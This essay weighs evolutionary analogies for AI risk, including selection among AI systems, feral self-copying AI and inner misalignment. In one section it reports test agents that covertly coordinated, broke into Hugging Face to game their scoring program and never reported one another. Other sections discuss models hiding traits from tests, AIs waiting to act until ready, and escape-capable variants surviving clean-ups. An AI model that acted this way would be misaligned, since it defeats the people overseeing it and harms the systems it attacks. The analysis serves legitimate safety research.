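The genes in a genome work together partly because inheritance is usually fair. Each of a parent's two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of reaching any given offspring, so most genes can spread only by helping the whole body reproduce. A few spread by biasing inheritance instead. Some male house mice carry one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, which impairs sperm that lack it. About 90% of their offspring inherit it, instead of half. Males with two copies are usually sterile. Genes elsewhere in the genome don't benefit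 from this bias, and the sterility makes them less likely to be passed on, so mutations that suppress the bias can spread.

Cells have even less to gain by competing. The 30 trillion or so cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and begin with the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but sperm or eggs from the same body can, and they carry nearly all the same genes. Starting each generation from one cell also removes most of the differences that built up among the parent's cells.

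New differences soon appear, however. A cell in the lining of the colon gains roughly 40 mutations a year. Damaged cells usually stop dividing or self-destruct, and the immune system destroys many of those that don't. If a cell escapes all of this, natural selection inside the body favours the cells that divide fastest. Thirty doublings turn one such cell into a billion, enough for a tumour about a centimetre wide. If the tumour kills the body, it nearly always dies too.

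Honeybees rely more on policing. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own son (0.5) than to a son of the queen (0.25), so she would spread more of her genes by laying her own eggs. But if the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages only about 0.15, so workers do best to eat one another's eggs and raise the queen's. In one set of measurements, workers laid about 7% of the male eggs, but only about one adult male in a thousand was a worker's son.

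This policing can fail too. Workers of the Cape honeybee, from the southern tip of Africa, can lay eggs that develop into female copies of themselves. In 1990 beekeepers moved some of these bees north, and the clones of a single worker have since spread among colonies of the local subspecies. Biologists have compared these clones to a cancer. The clones lay eggs instead of gathering food, the host colony collapses, and they move on to another.

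Copies of an AI could in some ways stay united more easily than cells or bees. They could inspect one another's files, whereas a bee cannot read another bee's genes. They could also delete a copy that had changed and replace it within minutes. But copies that learn from experience would diverge, as cells do when they mutate, and a check for altered files would flag useful learning as damage. If the copies never learned anything separately, a trick that fooled one would fool them all, much as one fungus could attack every cloned Gros Michel banana plant.

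The biological evidence therefore supports part of the case for one agent. Parts that share most of their interests and police one another can stay united for a very long time. But no body or colony has become a singleton. Each still competes with other bodies or colonies, because no animal has been able to plan how to exclude every rival from the Earth.

### Superintelligence as cancer

One argument against building a superintelligence compares it to a tumour. In the analogy, some cells in a community of bacteria worry about a future "super-cell" that would ignore the usual limits on growth, live forever and eat all the others. They conclude that ordinary cells are doomed, and that any cell that wants to survive must become a super-cell first.

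Ordinary cells did much better by cooperating. They formed bodies that could detect and destroy runaway cells, and some of those bodies, humans, are now looking for a cure for cancer. The astronauts who travelled to the Moon were each made of trillions of ordinary cells working together, rather than one giant cell. On this argument, people should likewise get better at cooperating instead of building a mind that none of them can control.

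The comparison is a good reminder that unlimited growth is not the only route to power, but it has three weaknesses as a prediction that cooperation will win.

The body's defences against cancer evolved over hundreds of millions of years, as many animals with poor defences died and left fewer descendants than others. Elephants, which have far more cells than humans, carry about 20 versions of a gene that helps damaged cells destroy themselves, whereas humans have one. Human civilisation has had no such history with superintelligence, and there is only one civilisation, so no other could replace it if its defences failed.

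Tumours also do not plan. Selection inside the body has no foresight, so a tumour can destroy its own food supply by killing its host. An AI that depended on human power stations could predict a similar problem and wait until it had its own. A few tumours have nevertheless survived the death of their hosts. One that spreads between dogs when they mate has outlived its original host by thousands of years.

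A body's cells come from one egg and share nearly all their genes, so they are more like copies of one AI than citizens of a democracy. The success of bodies is therefore evidence for the power of near-identical parts with a common interest. It is unclear whether people with very different interests could cooperate as closely, or would want to.

### Copies of one model acting together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

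OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on computer security problems, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest appear to have been copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had problems that were impossible to solve as instructed. They wanted to trick the program they thought would score their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn more about that program.

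The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but could help others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, as saying that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" on its systems.

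The agents are better described as a society than as a single mind. One agent promised to sacrifice its attempt, then tried to delay the sacrifice until another agent urged it to keep its word. Agents complained when others interfered with their work. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, which they wouldn't have needed if they could all count on being understood and trusted. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

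The sacrifices are less impressive than they sound, because many of the agents that made them believed they had already spoiled their own chances. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. It gives up an expected 0.02 passes, and the others gain an expected one. An agent would accept this if it cared more than a fiftieth as much about others' success as about its own. We would learn more from an agent that gave up a good chance of passing for a small benefit to the others.

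The agents' behaviour can also be explained without any deep unity of purpose. They had similar tasks, so one general way of cheating could help all of them, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this explains what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 21 in helping others or the group, with some showing both motives. The investigators did not have time to check this analysis closely, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

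A researcher could test whether copies of a model share a purpose by giving them tasks in which one copy can pass only if another fails. If they still cooperated, overlapping interests could not explain it.

The incident does show that the number of AI systems is a poor guide to the number of independent actors. This matters for a safeguard that Evans and colleagues recommend, in which AIs with different values check one another, as branches of government do. The agents at OpenAI often recognised that they and others were acting outside their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human or otherwise reporting it outside the group, and none did. An AI auditor would be of little use if it treated the systems it audits as its team.

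## Whether natural selection would act on AI systems

A population of AIs could become dangerous even if none of them planned it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. In his account, many companies and armies use many AIs, the most selfish ones spread furthest, and people lose control of decisions they handed over one at a time. This could happen, he argued, without anyone building a superintelligence with a bad goal.

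### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's first premise is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: they vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expects them to vary because a bank, an army and a student will each adapt a general model to their own needs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and imitate their rivals.

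Web browsers already evolve in this way, and even a company as powerful as Microsoft could not decide by itself which one would spread. Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows, but users left it for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

The selection comes from competition between companies. Suppose two companies let AIs run their advertising, but only one pays staff to check every campaign. If a year passes without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company without them can charge less. Hendrycks expects companies to hand over budgets, hiring and strategy to AIs in the same way, though none of them wants to lose control.

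His second premise is that selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made males protect every cub would leave fewer copies of itself.

Hendrycks's example of a trait that selection could act on in AIs is how strict their rules are. A company could tell its agent never to break the law, or just never to get caught breaking it. The agent with the weaker rule has all the other's options and more. If breaking the law brings in an extra £5 million a year and the chance of getting caught is 1%, the weaker rule is more profitable on average unless the fine is above £500 million. Selection could also favour AIs that seem useful, whether or not they are, because customers keep them, and AIs that run half a customer's business,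 because the customer hesitates to switch them off.

Selection sometimes favours helping others, but Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms behind this would not protect people from AIs for long. Vampire bats give blood to hungry neighbours, who may return the favour another night, but humans would eventually have little to offer a far more capable AI in return. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives that carry the same genes, and an AI has no such relationship with us. AIs might therefore cooperate with one another and not with humans.

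A weakness of the argument is that Hendrycks defines "selfish" very broadly. He uses it for any behaviour that spreads an AI at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this, so an AI that takes someone's job can count as selfish even if it does exactly what its owner asks. AIs that are selfish in this sense will plausibly spread, but that doesn't imply that they will lie to their owners or resist being switched off.

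### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and people have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or stopping them from mating. So we can't infer from the conditions alone whether selection will produce selfishness.

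Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AIs. He then predicts that AIs will be selfish because selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms breed, favours selfishness.

To make the difference more exact, they borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Lewontin's conditions give a yes or no answer, whereas a Darwinian space has several dimensions, and a population can be more or less Darwinian on each. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce without mutating. Empires can grow at one another's expense without clearly reproducing at all. Wolves, dogs and AI models differ on four of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss:

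| | Wolves | Pedigree dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Usual size of a change | Small | Small | Anything up to a complete redesign |
| What decides which ones reproduce | Hunger, disease and rivals | Breeders | Companies, customers and regulators |

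They consider the last row the most important. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces the definition of domestication as reproduction under human control to the nineteenth century. Today's AI models are domesticated by that definition, but that doesn't make them safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill.

Competition between companies need not favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and governments set standards. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

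The same calculation applies to these cases as to the £500 million fine. An airline that neglects safety can lose more than it saves, because its customers are on the plane. But an AI's mistakes may harm people who never chose to use it, and its owner may not notice the mistakes. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors, because it has far more uses and even its makers do not understand well how it works. But they add that early breeders knew nothing about genes either, and that not knowing how something works does not itself give selfish versions of it an advantage.

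People can select for a trait they don't want if they mistake it for one they do. Barnyard grass is a weed of rice fields. For centuries, farmers in China pulled up the plants they could tell from rice, so the ones that looked most like rice survived to set seed. Their weeding produced some strains that look so much like young rice that people weeding by hand miss them.

An AI that understood how people were testing it could pass the tests in a similar way. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so the argument assumes what it should prove. But selection can preserve a trait whatever first produced it, just as farmers spared weeds that already looked like rice. If training ever produces a model that hides a bad trait, developers who test only its behaviour will tend to keep it. Boudry and Friederich's stronger objection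 is that a Darwinian story also needs the trait to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

### How AIs could go feral

A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates. House cats are already partly feral, since people don't control how most of them breed. The equivalent for AI would be systems that copy themselves without human supervision, compete for computing time and money, and differ in ways that their copies inherit. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

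Escaping human control would not be enough by itself to subject AI systems to natural selection. A very capable AI might plan its own successors, and so choose which traits they have. Some ask why a superintelligence would submit to a clumsy process that it could replace with design. This is a good question about a single AI, but if there are thousands of rivals, each can design its successor with great care and still have no control over which of them spread.

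Feral AIs would also start with traits that people had given them. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. AIs that began obedient might stay somewhat obedient for a while, but if obedience made them easier to remove, selection would favour the less obedient ones.

### Danger below human-level intelligence

*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a similar distinction between a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the standard and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. The paper uses "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve.

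They think such systems could be dangerous long before any AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies. The virus has five genes and no brain, but it can change an infected dog's behaviour so that the dog bites others and passes it on. An AI that copied itself efficiently could do harm without manipulating anyone, because it would use electricity and computers that people also need.

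Experiments with simple programs support the general point. In Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The first program was 80 instructions long. Soon, parasites of about 45 instructions evolved that lacked the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Nobody had designed the parasites, and nothing in Tierra was intelligent. However, the programs could run only inside the simulation, so they never had to find a computer or avoid a person who wanted to delete them.

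The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also reports a warning that imperfect control of AI systems favours those that can escape it. Suppose a clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies of a feral AI but only half the copies of a rare variant, which initially makes up one in a million copies. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by 50. If both kinds regrow equally fast between clean-ups, the variant makes up about 86% of the population after four of them. The same process has made many bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

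The result depends on a resistant variant already existing and on the population having time to recover. A population of only a thousand copies may contain no such variant, and a second clean-up straight after the first would probably remove the ten or so survivors. Early, thorough action is therefore much more effective than repeated partial clean-ups.

### Intelligence and control

Müller and colleagues have a more specific objection to the comparison with dogs and cattle. They argue that developers select AIs for intelligence, which could help an AI escape, whereas breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them any better at escaping.

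In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), which updates his and Friederich's case, Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control. Chess is a poor test because skill at chess doesn't help a program escape human control, whereas skill at writing software or persuading people can help. But Boudry is right that being able to escape doesn't give a system a reason to. Müller and colleagues' argument shows that a bad trait does more harm as AIs improve, but not how likely the trait is.

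They also argue that developers can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10 million uses. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing this. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the failure will happen about a hundred times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), accepts this risk, but notes again that breeders worked for thousands of years with only outward traits to go on.

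### Who decides which models spread

Recent events mostly support the comparison with breeding, though the companies acting as breeders have not been fully in control. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training signals, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

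Boudry writes that a language model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. The case of GPT-4o suggests that this is too strong. Its agreeable manner brought it better ratings in training and later a few more months of use, although the model had no plan to survive. If flattery can spread in this way, so could a habit of hiding mistakes. Still, OpenAI made every decision, and it selected against the flattery once people complained.

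Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's claim that companies are racing towards better alignment, since newer models score better on tests of it. Domestication should produce this improvement, but so would models getting better at passing the tests without becoming better aligned. The scores therefore need support from evidence of how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being tested.

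Companies have less control over models whose weights they publish, because anyone can copy and alter the files and nobody can recall them. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than farming. Even if a company selects for docility, a later user may select for keeping people online or getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes AIs less likely to all end up alike. Breeding also includes selection for harmful purposes, such as when a criminal breeds an AI for fraud.

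Whether people choose what to copy or a program copies itself affects what anyone can do about the fraud, though the victim may not care. As long as people choose, courts can punish them and markets can reward them for choosing differently. Neither punishment nor reward has much effect on a program that copies itself.

### What later models inherit

A model adapted from published weights starts with nearly everything the original had learned. A model trained from scratch inherits from earlier models less directly, through reused data, designs and training methods, and sometimes through text those models wrote.

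A language model can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists, and it also came to prefer owls. The effect generally failed when the two models had different origins. AI systems can therefore inherit traits from earlier ones, but this depends on how a developer builds the next model, and a developer can stop it by starting again with different material.

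Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass freely between lineages. Bacteria give reason to doubt this, because they swap genes between species, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI might go further by predicting which abilities it needs and finding code that supplies them. A population of such AIs would be less like Darwin's wolves and could adapt much more quickly.

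The Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code, already combines variation with inheritance. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that it is still a breeding programme, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which versions have descendants. Boudry has the better case about the current machine, but it shows that a system can produce useful heritable changes by itself, so only the choice of tests keeps it from being an ecosystem.

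### Whether AIs can copy themselves

Researchers at Fudan University claim, in *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, that more than ten widely used models copied themselves in their experiments. Some had only 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also cite a system that copied itself without being explicitly told to, and models that made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could open the way to uncontrolled evolution.

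An AI system that can copy itself may still fail to sustain a lineage. Suppose each copy makes two more before it stops working, and defenders delete 60% of the new ones before they can copy themselves. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors on average, and the lineage dies out. If defenders delete only 40%, the average is 1.2, and the population grows about 9,000-fold in 50 generations. Demonstrating that a model can copy itself does not establish this average, so to know how close we are to feral AI, we would need to measure it on ordinary computers, whose owners and security staff try to remove the copies.

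The copies would also have to vary. Computers copy too accurately for errors to supply much variation, but a language model can change its own instructions or tools and pass on the changed version.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence that AI agents can escape the limits people set for them. It is weaker evidence of evolution, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, and they were trying to trick a scoring program, not to reproduce. Some of Boudry's readers thought the attack had already refuted him, but an agent can do a great deal of harm without reproducing.

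### Selection compared with a planning agent

A single planning agent could act as soon as it had a plan and the means to carry it out, whereas selection takes generations. How long that is depends on what counts as a generation. A model with 14 billion parameters fills about 28 gigabytes and takes around four minutes to copy over a fast connection. If each round of copying counts as a generation, a variant with a 1% advantage could go from 1% to 99% of a feral population in about two and a half days. In practice it would take longer, since each copy needs a computer and enough time for its advantage to make a difference.

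Selection among commercial models is far slower. If companies release a new generation every three months, the same 1% advantage would take about 230 years to have this effect. A variant that doubled its odds each generation would need only about three years. Competition between companies can therefore quickly spread traits that customers care about a great deal, but it could not fine-tune an AI for selfishness the way natural selection has fine-tuned animals.

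The warning signs would also differ. A capable planner that wanted to avoid being stopped would have a reason to behave well until it was ready. A feral population could not all agree to wait, because copies that held back would be overtaken by those that didn't. We might therefore see more and more unauthorised copies and failed clean-ups. The market version would be harder to notice, because each step would look like an ordinary business decision. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess how readily a whole system could evolve, as well as what the model inside it can do. They argue that without measurable thresholds, nobody will know when a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem.

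Boudry expects feral AIs to lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security companies, without a permanent winner. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that obedient AIs could hunt the feral ones. But parasites usually need their hosts, and an AI that could maintain its own power supply would not need us. The obedient AIs would also have to act against the feral ones, and none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reported the others to a human.

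The makers of a single superintelligent planner would have to give it safe goals or keep it contained to prevent disaster. If natural selection acts on AI systems, making one model safe is not enough, because less careful people could build others that spread further. Preventing disaster then requires measures that work across the whole population of AIs, such as stopping them from copying themselves, limiting the changes they can pass on, or making harmful behaviour a net disadvantage to them.

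Both sides support restricting how AI systems reproduce, which is the most direct measure. Müller and colleagues want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control, and Boudry backs a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he objects to their appeal to the precautionary principle, which he blames for delaying useful technologies such as nuclear power. A ban on release would hold back little useful technology by comparison, because most of what people want from AI doesn't require it to reproduce by itself.

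Complete central control is a much larger demand. It would probably end the publication of model weights, and whoever held control would decide which AIs could exist. That would protect people from runaway selection but also bring the world closer to a singleton.

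## What evolution suggests about the goals and abilities of trained AI

Writers on AI risk more often cite natural selection as a precedent for training than as a threat. Selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to leave descendants, yet many people use contraception. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise produce an AI with a different goal. A second, independent argument is that an AI's abilities might rise very suddenly, as human abilities did. Humans made stone tools for most of their history and then reached the Moon about 12,000 years after the first farms.

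### Contraception and sweeteners

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a well-known version of the argument about goals in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes can't reason about their genes, so they eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Humans can, but gaining that ability didn't make us eat and have sex for the sake of our genes. We invented condoms, and we would fight anyone who tried to take away our enjoyment of good food.

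Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener about 600 times as sweet as sugar that supplies practically no energy. A diet cola containing it still satisfies the drinker's evolved liking for calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's desires to depart from its training in ways just as hard to predict.

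Hubinger and colleagues made the same comparison in 2019, when they described how inner misalignment could arise in a neural network. Training adjusts a network based on its behaviour, so it can't select between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation it covers. The network may end up with either goal.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained network often ignored it and ran to the far right. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so its abilities had carried over to the new levels, but its pursuit of the coin had not. The mistake became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

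### A weak claim and a strong claim

People draw two conclusions from contraception and sweeteners. The weaker one is that selecting for something can produce a system that doesn't want it. One example is enough to establish this, and humans are an example. The stronger one is that selection will usually produce such a system, or that the system's desires will be very far from the target. The evidence comes from only one species, so it can't show how often this happens.

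Other animals don't supply more cases, because no animal before us could have wanted to spread its genes. None had the idea of a gene, so selection could not have favoured a desire for genetic fitness over simpler desires that led to the same behaviour. This applies even when the simpler desires misfire, as when male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a female's back but much bigger.

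A language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast number of descriptions of what people want before developers train it to be helpful, so it already has a detailed representation of helpfulness that the later training could attach to its goals. A reader of *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) made a similar point, contrasting this detail with the crude desires for food and comfort that humans start with.

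However, knowing what a process selected for doesn't make anyone want it. Evolutionary biologists understand genetic fitness well and still use contraception. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a clever enough AI would adopt its makers' goals once it understood them. It is a weaker reply to the point about language models, because biologists learned about fitness after their basic desires had formed, whereas a model already has the concept of helpfulness while training shapes its behaviour.

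### Whether genes contain our values

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison matches up the wrong processes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which would fit in 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between cells, so genes can't specify each one. They set up a brain that learns and a system of rewards for it to learn from, and most of what a person wants comes from experience. A love of ice cream, for example, is learned rather than inherited. A child tries some, the brain's reward system responds, and the child wants more.

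Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, concludes that a human lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than human evolution is. A forager 50,000 years ago and an office worker today had different experiences growing up, so they are like two systems trained separately on different data. People who argue from evolution usually treat them as one system that behaved well in training and badly after release. On Pope's account, the difference between their lives is little evidence of how far a trained model's behaviour will shift after release.

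Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asks in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) why this should make us feel any better about the likely results. If what a mind wants depends so much on the details of its experience, then an AI's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing for each new model. He has a point, but his argument no longer depends on evolution, and would be just as strong if humans had never invented contraception.

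Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for training, and instead offers a story in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave as many descendants as they can. She can't put that goal directly into their heads, so she gives them a brain that learns, and drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sugar. She tests some humans in Africa, where the drives work well, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

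When Ev returns, some people are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them. Others satisfy the urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Her test in Africa couldn't have revealed this use of the urge, because humans hadn't invented video games yet. Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, who will choose its drives but may not foresee what it does with them. An AI that invents new technologies will face choices that no test covered.

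The story answers Pope's objection, because Ev writes drives and leaves the rest to learning, as programmers do. But Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas programmers can watch an AI while it works, look inside it, and retrain it within weeks. Byrnes concedes that this makes a big difference, though he doubts that people will keep checking every step once AI systems can make discoveries by themselves.

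Ev is also fictional, so her surprise is not evidence. We have observed only that human behaviour changed a great deal as technology changed. How well a careful designer could have predicted that change is a matter of opinion.

### Eight billion people

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human evolution succeeded by the only standard that matters, which he takes to be population. There are 8 billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and he puts our score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape. He thinks it is a mistake to criticise how our minds work, as Soares does by pointing to condoms, when the result has been so good.

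A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers as such. It favours these genes at every step, even if their spread leaves everyone with fewer offspring, as it did with the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma.

By TekhneMakre's measure, people often miss opportunities. Byrnes notes that if we wanted to leave as many genetic descendants as possible, men would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. Instead, many clinics have to pay donors.

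Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre thought that selection between species was far too weak to matter here, and that Cannell had looked at what happened and then called it the target. TekhneMakre's argument is stronger, because no process could miss its target if we could choose the measure after seeing the result.

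Cannell is right that people judge a process by its results as well as by the motives it produces. A company that trained an AI to cure diseases would have little reason to object if the AI cured them only because it wanted tidy data. But such an AI might stop curing diseases if it found a source of tidier data than patients. Similarly, the human desire for sex led to children much more reliably before contraception let people separate the two.

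The human population may not stay high either. South Korean women now have about 0.75 children each on average, well below the 2.1 or so needed for a stable population. At that rate, 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. One of Cannell's readers replied that the world average was still 2.3, and that groups with more children will replace those with fewer. Natural selection would then reverse the decline, but it would take many generations. Developers can correct an AI much faster if they still control it.

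Cannell also argues that if intelligent species usually became too clever to reproduce, we should find traces of some that died out, such as the ruins of dinosaur cities. But there would also be no ruins if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build cities. With only one known case, we can't conclude from the lack of ruins that evolution usually succeeds, or from contraception that it usually fails.

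### Whether the target stayed still

Another objection is that selection never had one steady target to miss. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until factories blackened the trees they rested on. Birds then found the pale moths more easily, so dark ones became common, and the pale ones returned after the air became cleaner. Developers, by contrast, can reward a model for the same thing throughout training, which should make it more likely to learn what they intended.

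The reply about AlphaZero and checkmate applies here too, since the measure of success stayed the same when the favoured colour changed. But a steady measure of success doesn't give an animal a steady set of rewards to learn from, so the objection still has some merit.

Developers also change what they reward during training. A typical language model first learns to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and then to pass automated tests in subjects such as programming. A model could pick up habits at one stage that conflict with the aims of the next. The difference between evolution and training is therefore smaller than the objection assumes, although developers could reduce these conflicts if they tried.

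The standard argument also oversimplifies the history of contraception. People limited the size of their families long before the pill. Among the Ayoreo, a people of Bolivia who lived by foraging, 54 of 141 births studied by the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have fewer children than farmers because infants are hard to carry when a group is on the move, while children on a farm can help with the work. Our ancestors therefore also weighed children against other things. Most people today still either have children or want them.

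So humans still have the desires that selection gave them. We like sugar, sex and children, and all of these once helped our ancestors to leave descendants. The same desires now have different effects. This fits the weak claim well, but it doesn't support the more alarming picture in which a system's old goals vanish and unrelated ones replace them.

### The sharp left turn

The argument about ability is part of a prediction that Soares calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI will at some point become good enough at subjects far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to threaten the whole world. He also expects that its good behaviour will not carry over to the new situations that these abilities create. He compares the AI's new abilities to those of humans, who reached the Moon with brains that had evolved for other purposes, without generations of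 selection against bad rocket engineers.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a post on LessWrong, complains that many readers remember the comparison but miss the mechanism behind it. Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in a 2022 essay as a difference in how beliefs and goals get corrected. If an engineer has a false belief about steel, the bridge falls down and the engineer learns something. False beliefs lead to failures like this in every subject, so a mind that learns from its mistakes can become good at all of them. Having the wrong goal doesn't cause this kind of failure, so an AI's goals get corrected only in situations where its trainers notice a problem and respond.

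Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that good behaviour should carry over further than ability, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a virus that would kill millions, but they are firmly against anyone making one. An AI could learn their opinion long before it was able to make the virus. This is a good reason to expect a model to know what people want in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that the model will act on that knowledge, which is the question the argument about goals was meant to answer.

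### Culture kept what each lifetime had learned

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped, but he thinks we know why and that the reason doesn't apply to AI. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit its genes but have to start learning again. Humans pass on part of what they learn through speech, teaching and writing, so each generation can build on what the previous one learned.

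This matters because learning is so much faster than natural selection. Pope estimated the difference as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A generation lasts 20 years | About 630 million seconds |
| A brain makes at least two small updates per second | About 1.26 billion updates per generation |
| One part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes part of lasting culture | About 126,000 lasting updates |
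| Natural selection makes one update per generation | Culture is about 100,000 times faster |

The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more. It could also be worth much less, since selection can change many genes at once. In the calculation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 10,000 could in principle gain up to 600 bits per generation. If each lasting update in a brain were worth only one bit, culture would still be about 200 times faster than selection at that rate. The exact figure is very uncertain, but culture is much faster under most reasonable assumptions.

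On this account, the abilities of individual brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when people began to preserve what they learned. An enormous amount of learning had been lost over the course of evolution, so there was a lot to gain by keeping it.

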